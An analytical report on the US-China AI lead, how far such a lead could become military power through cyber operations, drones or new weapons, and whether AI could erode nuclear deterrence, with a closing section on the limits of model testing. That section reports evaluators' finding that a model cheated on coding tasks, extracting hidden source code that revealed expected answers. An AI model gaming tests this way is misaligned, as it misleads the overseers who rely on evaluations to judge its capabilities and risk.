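Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch also compared open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. The best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months, or eight ECI points, since January.

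People often use the gap between open and closed models to estimate the gap between China and the United States, because the leading open models are mostly Chinese. The strongest in Epoch's data was Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot. But this measure can overstate or understate China's lag. Google and OpenAI also publish open models, and Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best work closed, in which case the open-closed gap overstates how far behind China is. American companies also have unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger than any public comparison shows. The choice of unit also matters, because at 14 points a year, a gap of eight points is closer to seven months than to four.

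A comparison limited to cyber tasks may be more useful for military purposes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put the best open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier on these tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. An October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models in a comparison covering cyber, software engineering, science, reasoning and mathematics.

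Other reports say the lead has nearly gone. Stanford's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). In October The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That estimate compares DeepSeek's 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4 on LiveBench, a public test. A two-point gap in test scores is weak evidence of how far ahead the leader is in time, since it may have passed 81 a month ago or a year ago, and even weaker evidence of an advantage in war.

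By late November, the argument had shifted back toward a wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the gap could reach nine months, because Washington had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American labs had made their models harder to distil (that is, to use their outputs to train a new model). The nine-month figure was partly a forecast. Most measurements in months fall between four and eight, regardless of which country's newspapers report them.

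Nobody seems to know whether a lead of that size is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes talking to people in Washington who wanted the United States to get further ahead before slowing down. When she asked how far ahead it would have to be, none of them had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". A government can't use that as a threshold for slowing down, because no lead would satisfy it.

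### Do leads compound?

A lead compounds if being ahead helps a country get further ahead. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in AI dominance expect this to happen once AI systems can do most AI research. They think even a small lead would then keep growing, so rivals could never catch up.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. By algorithmic efficiency they mean how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. For the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the requirement has fallen by a factor of 700 since then. Progress accelerates without any extra researchers or chips if

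ε₁ + (ε₂ × ε₃) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. ε₁ describes how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones, and it is low when good ideas become harder to find. ε₂ describes how much the search for better algorithms speeds up as models become more capable, and ε₃ describes how much models improve as algorithms get better. With made-up values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, ε₁ + ε₂ε₃ is 0.8 and the acceleration fades. If models became better researchers and ε₂ rose to 1.3, the sum would be 1.05 and the acceleration would sustain itself.

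They convert this condition into ECI points so they can compare it with real data. Each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate, from engineers' reports about AI assistance, that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. So the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although they see signs that it is strengthening. A shortage of human judgement, data, or chips for experiments could also limit it.

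The estimate deserves little weight as a number. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), the research organisation where they work, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities cannot shoot towards infinity unless the time for one trip around the loop rapidly shrinks towards zero. That condition is demanding because training runs and experiments take time. But growth can be faster than exponential without going to infinity, and that might be enough for military superiority.

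A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still favour the leader. If each ECI point makes research 9 per cent more productive, a lead of eight points makes the leader's research about twice as productive as its rival's (1.09⁸ ≈ 1.99). Cunningham and colleagues do not draw this inference, which assumes that the estimate applies equally in both countries. If it is roughly right, the American lead should be growing.

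The gap between open and closed models has not clearly grown. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, finds that the gap on the ECI has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, from about three months to four, while AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed. Something has offset any advantage the leader gets from its own models. Followers can read published research and avoid the leader's dead ends. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have also kept up by evading export controls and distilling American models on a large scale.

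Anthropic thinks that without evasion and copying the lead would compound. More computing power allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and AI researchers will speed up that cycle. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, and believes stricter controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The estimate leaves out other chipmakers on both sides, but the difference in computing power is clearly very large. So far it has produced a lead of only several months, which suggests either that evasion and copying are very effective, as Anthropic says, or that chips matter less than it thinks. Tighter controls would help to show which explanation is right, and the forecast of a nine-month gap is an early hint in favour of Anthropic's.

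Cheating can create a growing lead even if leads do not compound. If American companies stopped completely while Chinese companies secretly continued at their present pace, a seven-month American lead would disappear in seven months, and after a year the Chinese companies would be five months ahead and still gaining. Secrecy would slow their progress, though any feedback from using AI to do AI research would speed it up.

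### Cyberattacks, drones and weapons nobody has invented

A country could turn a lead in AI into military power without touching its rival's nuclear forces, whose vulnerability is a separate question. The three main routes differ most in how much they depend on physical things. Nobody has measured how long each route takes, so the times in the table are rough judgements based on the evidence in this section.

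| Route | Conversion time | Physical inputs | What the rival can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Days to weeks once a model exists, longer against isolated networks | Chips and electricity to run the model | Repair software with its own models, disconnect critical systems, keep manual backups |
| Autonomous conventional forces | Weeks for new software on existing drones, years for new factories and vehicles | Minerals, motors, batteries, chips, explosives, transport | Jam, disperse, put up nets, stockpile, build its own drones |
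| Weapons not yet invented | Unknown, but at least the time to build and test them | Unknown, probably new materials and production lines | Hard to prepare in advance, may copy the weapon or deter its use |

A lead in AI can be turned into military advantage fastest in cyber operations, because the product of the research is already software. AISI tests models on simulated networks. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives most models ten runs each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

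Some American models had already gone much further. GPT-5.5, released in April, became the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, completed the range "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 is significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. In the institutes' test of how far models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent and Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent.

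One success in ten attempts is very little evidence about reliability, because the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. More importantly for a war, the ranges have no active defenders, and a model is not penalised for tripping an alarm. The results show that a model can find its way through a vulnerable network when nobody is trying to stop it. In wartime, people and software would be actively defending a military network.

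Weisiger thinks cyber operations are where advanced AI has the best chance of outperforming humans, but he doubts that they could leave an enemy defenceless. Cyberattacks have been damaging, but none has disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use whatever cyber capabilities it had. He also points out that AI has no reliable way to reach systems physically disconnected from outside networks.

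Defenders can use the same models. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. But repairs help only once they reach users, and Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox repairs into working attacks before then. A few months' lead in cyber capability is therefore valuable mainly to a country that uses it to repair its own systems first, or to attack a rival that has been slow to repair its own.

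Drones are further along in practice. Ferguson attributes 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties to them, and describes a 20-mile-wide belt along the front where a soldier may survive for only minutes. AI now helps to find targets almost in real time. He expects much larger forces to follow, directed by AI because no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day. A lead in AI models would make such a force more effective, but a country would still have to build the weapons. If one side has twice as many drones and the other has better software, the outcome depends on how much better the software is, which no benchmark measures.

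The last route, a wonder weapon, is the one that believers in AI dominance rely on most and the hardest to assess. Amadori and colleagues collect the believers' examples, including novel weapons of mass destruction and "fog-of-war machines" that would make battlefield information untrustworthy. Weisiger replies that, almost by definition, we cannot say what a wonder weapon would look like, so we cannot say how to defend against it. Such weapons may still be possible, as atomic bombs were in 1935, when hardly any government was preparing for them. But a weapon nobody has imagined would still have to be designed, tested and produced, and an estimate of how fast AI could deliver it is mostly a guess about how much of that work can be done on a computer.

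### Could a few months decide a war?

Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim is more careful than its reputation. In the passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says it is "plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. When progress is fast enough, a short lead does mean a large gap in AI capability. But to win with a six-month lead, the leader has to turn its better models into military capability in the field before the rival catches up, then fight and win in the time that remains. Aschenbrenner also writes that older militaries would become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years", a slower timeline that is easier to believe.

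Ferguson makes a different case for AI as a decisive force. Nuclear weapons aside, he argues, military power will depend on drone manufacturing capacity, AI capabilities and infrastructure, training data, and the political and organisational ability to use them all. He invests in AI companies, so he too may gain if readers believe him. But his best examples suggest that having the best models isn't enough to win. In his view the United States, with the world's leading AI industry, lost a war this year against Iran that it should have won, because its armed forces had too few drones and too many expensive old weapons. If he is right, a state should worry more about a rival's factories and willingness to reorganise than about its next model.

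There is some historical evidence that a lead in AI would turn into power slowly. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new general-purpose technology through their whole economies over those that led in inventing it, and that this spread took decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect similar delays in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), because organisations change slowly and are cautious where mistakes can kill. Both arguments are stronger for peacetime than for war. Ukraine's army changed its whole way of fighting within about three years because it would otherwise have been defeated. Ding's argument is also about long-run economic power, and wars can be lost much faster, sometimes within a month.

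Bauschard's reply to Amodei seems the most useful for a government because it replaces the general question with smaller ones that can be answered. He asks whether the advantage is offensive or defensive, whether it works outside a benchmark and at scale, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will last beyond the next model release. He gives the example of a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could neither stop the attacks nor recover from them. That would be a serious advantage regardless of who led the general rankings. Present evidence shows an American lead of some months, which is larger on some cyber tasks, and a Chinese advantage in manufacturing, but nothing like the advantage in his example for either country.

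Whether an AI lead threatens a country's survival also depends on the country. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and China claims it as its territory. If a Chinese lead in autonomous forces allowed an invasion to succeed within weeks, before help could arrive, Taiwan would lose its self-government. The United States, with its nuclear deterrent, would survive the same defeat. Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defenders even harder to dislodge, which should help Taiwan, but a blockaded island may not stay well supplied. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore be safe for both and still endanger a third party such as Taiwan.

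## Could AI take away a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons?

A rival's AI lead threatens the survival of a nuclear-armed state, such as the United States or China, only if it lets the rival remove or get around that state's ability to retaliate. Removing that ability is extremely hard because the rival would have to neutralize almost all of the state's nuclear weapons at the same time.

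Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, leaves nuclear deterrence intact, whoever builds it first will not "rule the world". Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, make a similar case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth but little power to make it do anything it strongly objects to.

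Nuclear deterrence protects a state's survival much better than its influence. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the United States itself. If a country loses the AI race but keeps its deterrent, Goldstein and Salib expect it to lose its power to police the world but still be able to defend its own territory.

A patient leading state might also get its way without disabling its rival's nuclear weapons. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a leading state that demands one small concession after another, none of them worth a nuclear war, while its economy outgrows its rival's. The main objection, which the essay also gives, is that nobody can predict which small demand will make a frightened leader escalate. This method would probably take years, and the rival could leave an AI agreement long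 before the process was complete.

### What protects retaliation

Submarines are the best protected weapons. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. Mobile launchers are large lorries that carry missiles by road and can be hidden in tunnels or under netting. Silos cannot be hidden, but they are hardened, so an attacker needs almost a direct hit on each one. If a state has several kinds of launcher, and many of each, an attacker must solve several different problems in the same few minutes.

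The order to retaliate has to get through as well. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and mobile command centres, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Some states have also prepared for the death of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate. The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, which Winter-Levy describes as designed to trigger retaliation automatically. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed, and that in most accounts it passed launch authority to local commanders if the general staff did not respond.

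AI might help an attacker get past these protections in three ways. It could find the launchers for a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. It could disrupt the command system so that launch orders don't arrive. It could also make missile defence cheap enough to stop any missiles the strike missed.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

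As a made-up example, suppose that a country has 100 launchers with one warhead each. An attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying any one of them, whatever happens to the others. Five launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent

To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, an attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each one (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

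Missile defence makes the attacker's task much easier. If it stops 90 per cent of the surviving warheads, each of the original 100 has a 0.5 per cent chance of arriving (0.05 × 0.1), and the chance that none arrives rises to about 61 per cent (0.995¹⁰⁰). Without a first strike, the same defence would almost certainly fail, since ten of the 100 warheads would get through on average.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that no warhead arrives, without defences | Chance that no warhead arrives, if defences stop 90% of survivors |
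|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 61% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

The number of layers therefore matters more than the quality of any one system. With these defences, an attacker can miss ten times as many launchers and still have the same 90 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. The country under attack also benefits from having several kinds of launcher. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of eliminating all the submarines, and the same chance for the mobile launchers and for the silos, it has only a 73 per cent chance of eliminating everything (0.9³).

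These calculations assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which is unlikely in a real war. Suppose instead that the attacker can destroy all 100 launchers if it has found a particular flaw in the defender's forces, and none if it hasn't, and that there is a 95 per cent chance it has found the flaw. Five launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per cent. A successful attack on the command system could have a similar effect, because it would disable many launchers at once.

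A single failure that affects the strikes on every launcher can also ruin the attack. An attacker might calculate a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers but overlook a 20 per cent chance that cheap decoys fool its sensors everywhere. Its chance of destroying all the launchers would then be 72 per cent, not 90, and if the decoys worked, most of the launchers might survive. An AI system that interpreted the data on every launcher would be a likely source of such a failure. Submarines are a particular problem because all the warheads on a submarine survive or sink together. If one submarine with 100 warheads escaped, a defence that stopped 90 per cent of them would still let ten through on average.

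### Three very different arsenals

On paper, China is much easier to disarm than the United States or Russia. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026 and Russia about 4,400. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 in February. The difference is proportionally even larger for warheads already on missiles or at bomber bases. The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, citing the SIPRI yearbook that contains *World nuclear forces*, reports that the United States and Russia each have more than 1,700 of these, while China may have up to 34.

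| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the stockpile | About 3,700 | About 4,400 | About 620 |
| Deployed warheads | Over 1,700 | Over 1,700 | Perhaps up to 34 |
| Mobile launchers on land | None | Yes | Yes |
| Missile submarines | Ohio class, replacement about 17 months late | Newer Borei class replacing Soviet-era boats | Type 094, refitted with longer-range missiles |
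| Main weakness against an attacker with better AI | All land-based missiles are in fixed silos | No frontier AI industry of its own | Few warheads, most of them stored apart from their launchers |

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how ready its nuclear forces are. The Pentagon believes that China has put more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields, and American officials have said privately that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) say they have found no confirmation of the submarine claim. They also think Xi Jinping is unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times, given his purge of officers, including leaders of the missile force.

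China's arsenal is growing, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. But American forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon counted only a little over 200 in 2020.

Readiness matters because an attacker can choose when to strike. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind, because the bombers are then at their airfields, the mobile launchers are in their garrisons, and only a handful of submarines are hidden at sea. China's forces look most exposed in that situation. But states seldom start nuclear wars without a crisis first, and China would probably have moved its launchers onto the roads before a quarrel became serious enough for Washington to consider a strike.

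The difference in arsenals gives Chinese planners a second reason, besides the American lead in computing power, to fear the other side's cheating on an AI agreement more than American planners do. If China cheated and took the lead, it would still have only about 620 warheads to disarm a country with six times as many, some of them on submarines that it might have to attack by striking large areas of ocean. If the United States cheated, it would have far more warheads to use against an arsenal with far fewer weapons to find.

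### Could AI find everything?

The technical case that deterrence could fail starts with tracking submarines, which Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* is physically possible but has so far been too expensive. He writes that in some conditions a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar can detect from space, and that some lasers can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Satellites would see a submarine only now and then, so he proposes adding underwater drones to follow it.

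Winter-Levy doubts that an attacker could track submarines well enough to prevent retaliation. The search would cover tens of millions of square miles, and most underwater drones have little endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances. Navies could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. Horowitz adds that the number of sensors required would depend on advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI. Better software can pick a faint signal out of noise, but only if the signal reaches a sensor.

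Mobile launchers are more vulnerable to AI, because finding them largely involves recognising patterns in pictures and signals that governments already collect. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably has more of this data than its analysts can review, and that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bomb. But a launcher can move after a satellite sees it and before a weapon arrives. Its owner can also drive it faster, cover roads with netting or build decoys, none of which requires advanced AI.

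History gives some support to both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale says it could track almost all of those carrying nuclear missiles. He also describes a secret 1983 American study which found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Winter-Levy replies that the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once. Still, the Soviet Union was slow to correct the weakness, so a nuclear power can stay more vulnerable than it should be for a long time.

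The command system is the hardest part for outsiders to assess. Goldstein and Salib write that American nuclear weapons are not networked and nobody can hack them directly, but that the systems that transmit launch orders may be open to attack. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects an attack on command to delay retaliation by minutes or hours, not to prevent it. Even a delay could help the attacker by giving it more time to hunt for the remaining launchers. But a state's nuclear networks are probably among its best defended, and its defenders will have AI too. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real network without risking discovery.

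### Would missile defence become cheap?

A cost-exchange ratio compares the cost of an extra weapon with the cost of stopping it. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles has a large advantage. He thinks AI could reverse this by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork. If interceptors fell to $100,000 each while missiles still cost $1 million, defence would cost a tenth as much as attack.

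The example assumes interceptors become a hundred times cheaper, but he predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by "an order of magnitude", or about tenfold. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

The company accounts he cites do not easily support even a tenfold fall in costs. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration takes 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and launching the product. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, and nothing else changed, costs would fall by between a half and about two-thirds. To reach a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to remove at least two-thirds of the cost of making and launching.

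That is conceivable, since manufacturing costs include engineers' salaries and expensive components. One navigation device for satellites can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale expects larger savings in defence, where regulation and security clearances raise prices.

The price of one interceptor also understates the cost of stopping one missile. Interceptors in orbit are spread around the planet, so most are too far away to reach a missile when it takes off. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors, and a modern missile that climbs faster would take many more. Even at $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million.

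Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in space. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, they could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area. That might be enough to stop the missiles left after a successful first strike, which is his intended use, but it would not protect against Russia's full force. Today's American system is much further from either goal. It has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target, so firing one at each warhead would stop about 24.

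The defender can also avoid the competition in interceptors by adding decoys, which usually cost much less than the interceptors they waste, or by using other delivery systems, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

Above all, the cost-exchange ratio reverses only if the rival's costs stay where they are. That is a fair assumption for Russia, which has no frontier AI industry, but a poor one for China, which is several months behind the United States in models and ahead in manufacturing. If AI makes American interceptors cheaper, it will probably make Chinese missiles and decoys cheaper soon afterwards.

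### Who would adapt first?

Both sides of the debate agree that the danger depends on whether the threatened state can adapt before its rival's AI lead becomes a military advantage. If it can't, it faces what Winter-Levy calls a window of vulnerability.

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would take two to five years to build what it needs, starting in the mid-2030s. A rival would see much of this happening, because nobody can launch tens of thousands of satellites secretly, although their purpose might be easier to hide. If the lead were eight months, which is towards the upper end of current estimates, the rival would match the models the leader started with at least 16 months before the project was finished. The leader would have better models by then, and Pimpale expects it to answer each countermeasure faster than the rival can invent the next. Even so, a short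 lead might not be enough for a project that takes this long.

Governments are also slow to adapt when they need new weapons. Kristensen and Korda report that America's next land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost, so the current missiles will have to serve until at least 2050. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule. A threatened state would therefore have to rely first on the weapons it already has, for example by sending more submarines to sea, dispersing launchers or loading more silos.

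A secret breakthrough in software would leave much less time. If the United States used a new model to analyse pictures and signals it already collects, there would be no building project for China to notice. Winter-Levy thinks a more serious window could open this way. This is also the kind of gain a state cheating on an AI agreement could most easily hide. Under the timing condition for existential defection, conversion time would be short and detection delay long. But such a system would mainly threaten launchers on land. To threaten submarines, the attacker would probably still need new sensors in the water or in orbit, which take years to build.

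*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that nuclear weapons would mostly give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to improve its own AI and deterrent. The paper concludes that a large American lead probably could not undermine China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry. Russia might eventually fall so far behind that its weapons could not save it from political collapse. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them.

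### How sure would an attacker have to be?

Lalwani imagines officials telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the system enough to start a nuclear war. Lalwani doubts that any system could justify such confidence, because it would also have to identify every decoy with complete certainty.

Experts disagree about whether near certainty is necessary. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons achieves very little, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. A tenth of China's stockpile, for example, is 62 warheads. The American government has instead long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is far better than losing 20 and that weapons which make this difference are worth having. Tolerance for losses also varies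 between attackers, and Pimpale thinks that authoritarian governments and states already at war may accept more of them.

The disagreement matters more for crises than for survival. A government that expects to lose two cities is very unlikely to start a nuclear war for a trade advantage, but in a confrontation over Taiwan it might take more risks than one that expects to lose 20. Partial success in finding Chinese launchers could give the United States an advantage in a crisis without giving it the power to end China's independence. That success would threaten China's survival only if American leaders were desperate enough to accept the remaining retaliation, or believed there would be none.

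### When a state fears for its deterrent

A capability that does not exist can still be dangerous if a rival believes it does. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a 2018 RAND Corporation study, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy would depend at least as much on what adversaries thought it could do as on what it could do. That conclusion has held up better than most forecasts about AI from that year.

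Horowitz predicts that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A state that lacks this confidence may adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land, or authorize local commanders in advance to launch. It may also rely more on AI to detect an attack. Each of these steps makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation but also raises the risk of starting a war by mistake.

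In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely indicated an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. No AI was involved, but an officer in his position today might have been trained to trust an AI system over his own judgement. That system would have learned to recognise an attack largely from simulations, since there is no large record of real nuclear attacks.

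Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest early on, when people believe a new technology works better than it does. In a nuclear rivalry, the attacker may trust its tracking system too much, and the defender may overestimate that system and rely too heavily on its own AI for warning.

Horowitz admits that there is hardly any evidence about how armed forces will behave, but he gives good reasons to expect caution. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike losing control of them. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, apparently in supporting work such as maintenance and training rather than in decisions to launch. Horowitz expects more risk-taking from states that feel weak, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, and from autocracies that do not trust their own soldiers to obey a launch order.

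China has already taken several steps that a government seeking a surer deterrent would take. It has built three silo fields, is developing an early-warning system, and may have begun to keep a few warheads on missiles. The build-up started well before anyone proposed an AI agreement, so it is not evidence that Beijing fears American AI. But it could make China quicker to launch just as AI gives it new reasons to worry. The United States and Russia now know less about each other's forces, because the last treaty that required them to exchange figures expired in February 2026.

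A small increase in risk each year adds up. In another made-up example, a more nervous posture raises the chance of accidental nuclear war by half a percentage point a year, which adds about a 10 per cent chance over 20 years (1 − 0.995²⁰). A government might accept that risk to protect itself from an AI capability that its rival never had. Lalwani therefore wants officials to be careful when they talk about racing to build a wonder weapon. A president who says that whoever wins AI wins gives Beijing another reason to put its missiles on alert.

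## What would a government need to know, and can it know it?

To judge whether a rival could threaten its survival by breaking an AI agreement, a government needs to know how good the rival's best AI systems are, how good its own are, whether the gap is growing, how far each side has turned its models into military capability, how vulnerable each side's forces are, and what the rival believes. The errors in the table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of them.

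| What a government needs to know | Who holds the information | How it could find out | How wrong it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's best AI systems | The rival's laboratories | Test the models they release, spy on the rest | By several months for released models, by an unknown amount for secret ones |
| Its own best AI systems | Its own companies | Test them with the companies' help | More than twentyfold, on one measure of one model |
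| Whether the gap is widening | Nobody for certain | Repeat the same tests on both sides' models for years | Even the direction is in doubt |
| How far each side has turned models into military capability | Armed forces and their suppliers | Satellites, purchasing records, exercises, spies | At least 35-fold, in one American forecast of Soviet missile launchers |
| How vulnerable each side's forces are | Partly the owner, partly any attacker that has found a flaw | Audits, mock attacks, spies | Completely, if a disabled deterrent still looks intact |
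| What the rival believes | A few leaders, who may not have made up their minds | Speeches, budgets, military alerts, stolen documents | By a lot, because leaders bluff |

Facts about AI models are the easiest to collect, because companies release many of their models for anyone to test. But a rival with better models still has to build weapons and defeat an enemy's forces, so facts about armies and leaders matter more. Watching chips and data centres would show how much computing power a rival has, but not what its army can do with it.

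### What tests of AI models can measure

Testers can have a company's full cooperation and still be unsure how capable its model is. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The test uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

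METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, that difference would equal about 18 months of progress, more than twice the American lead over China on most measures.

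Whether an AI's cheating should count as success depends on the task. If an AI breaks into a network by a route its instructions ruled out, an attacker might still count that as a success, because the AI got in. But an engineer who asks for a better torpedo has no use for one that only passes the tests.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how a newer OpenAI model did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long conversations. It still scored 96.7 per cent with that harness when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none".

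OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Many journalists nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that Sol scored with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage did the same. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

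Intelligence analysts could easily make a similar mistake about a rival. Suppose American testers download a Chinese model, run it with their own harness and get a score of 63 per cent. The Chinese developers might be getting nearly 100 per cent with software they never published.

Governments also depend on companies for facts about their own country's models. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the results. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR also relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI when it judged that the model could not fully automate AI research.

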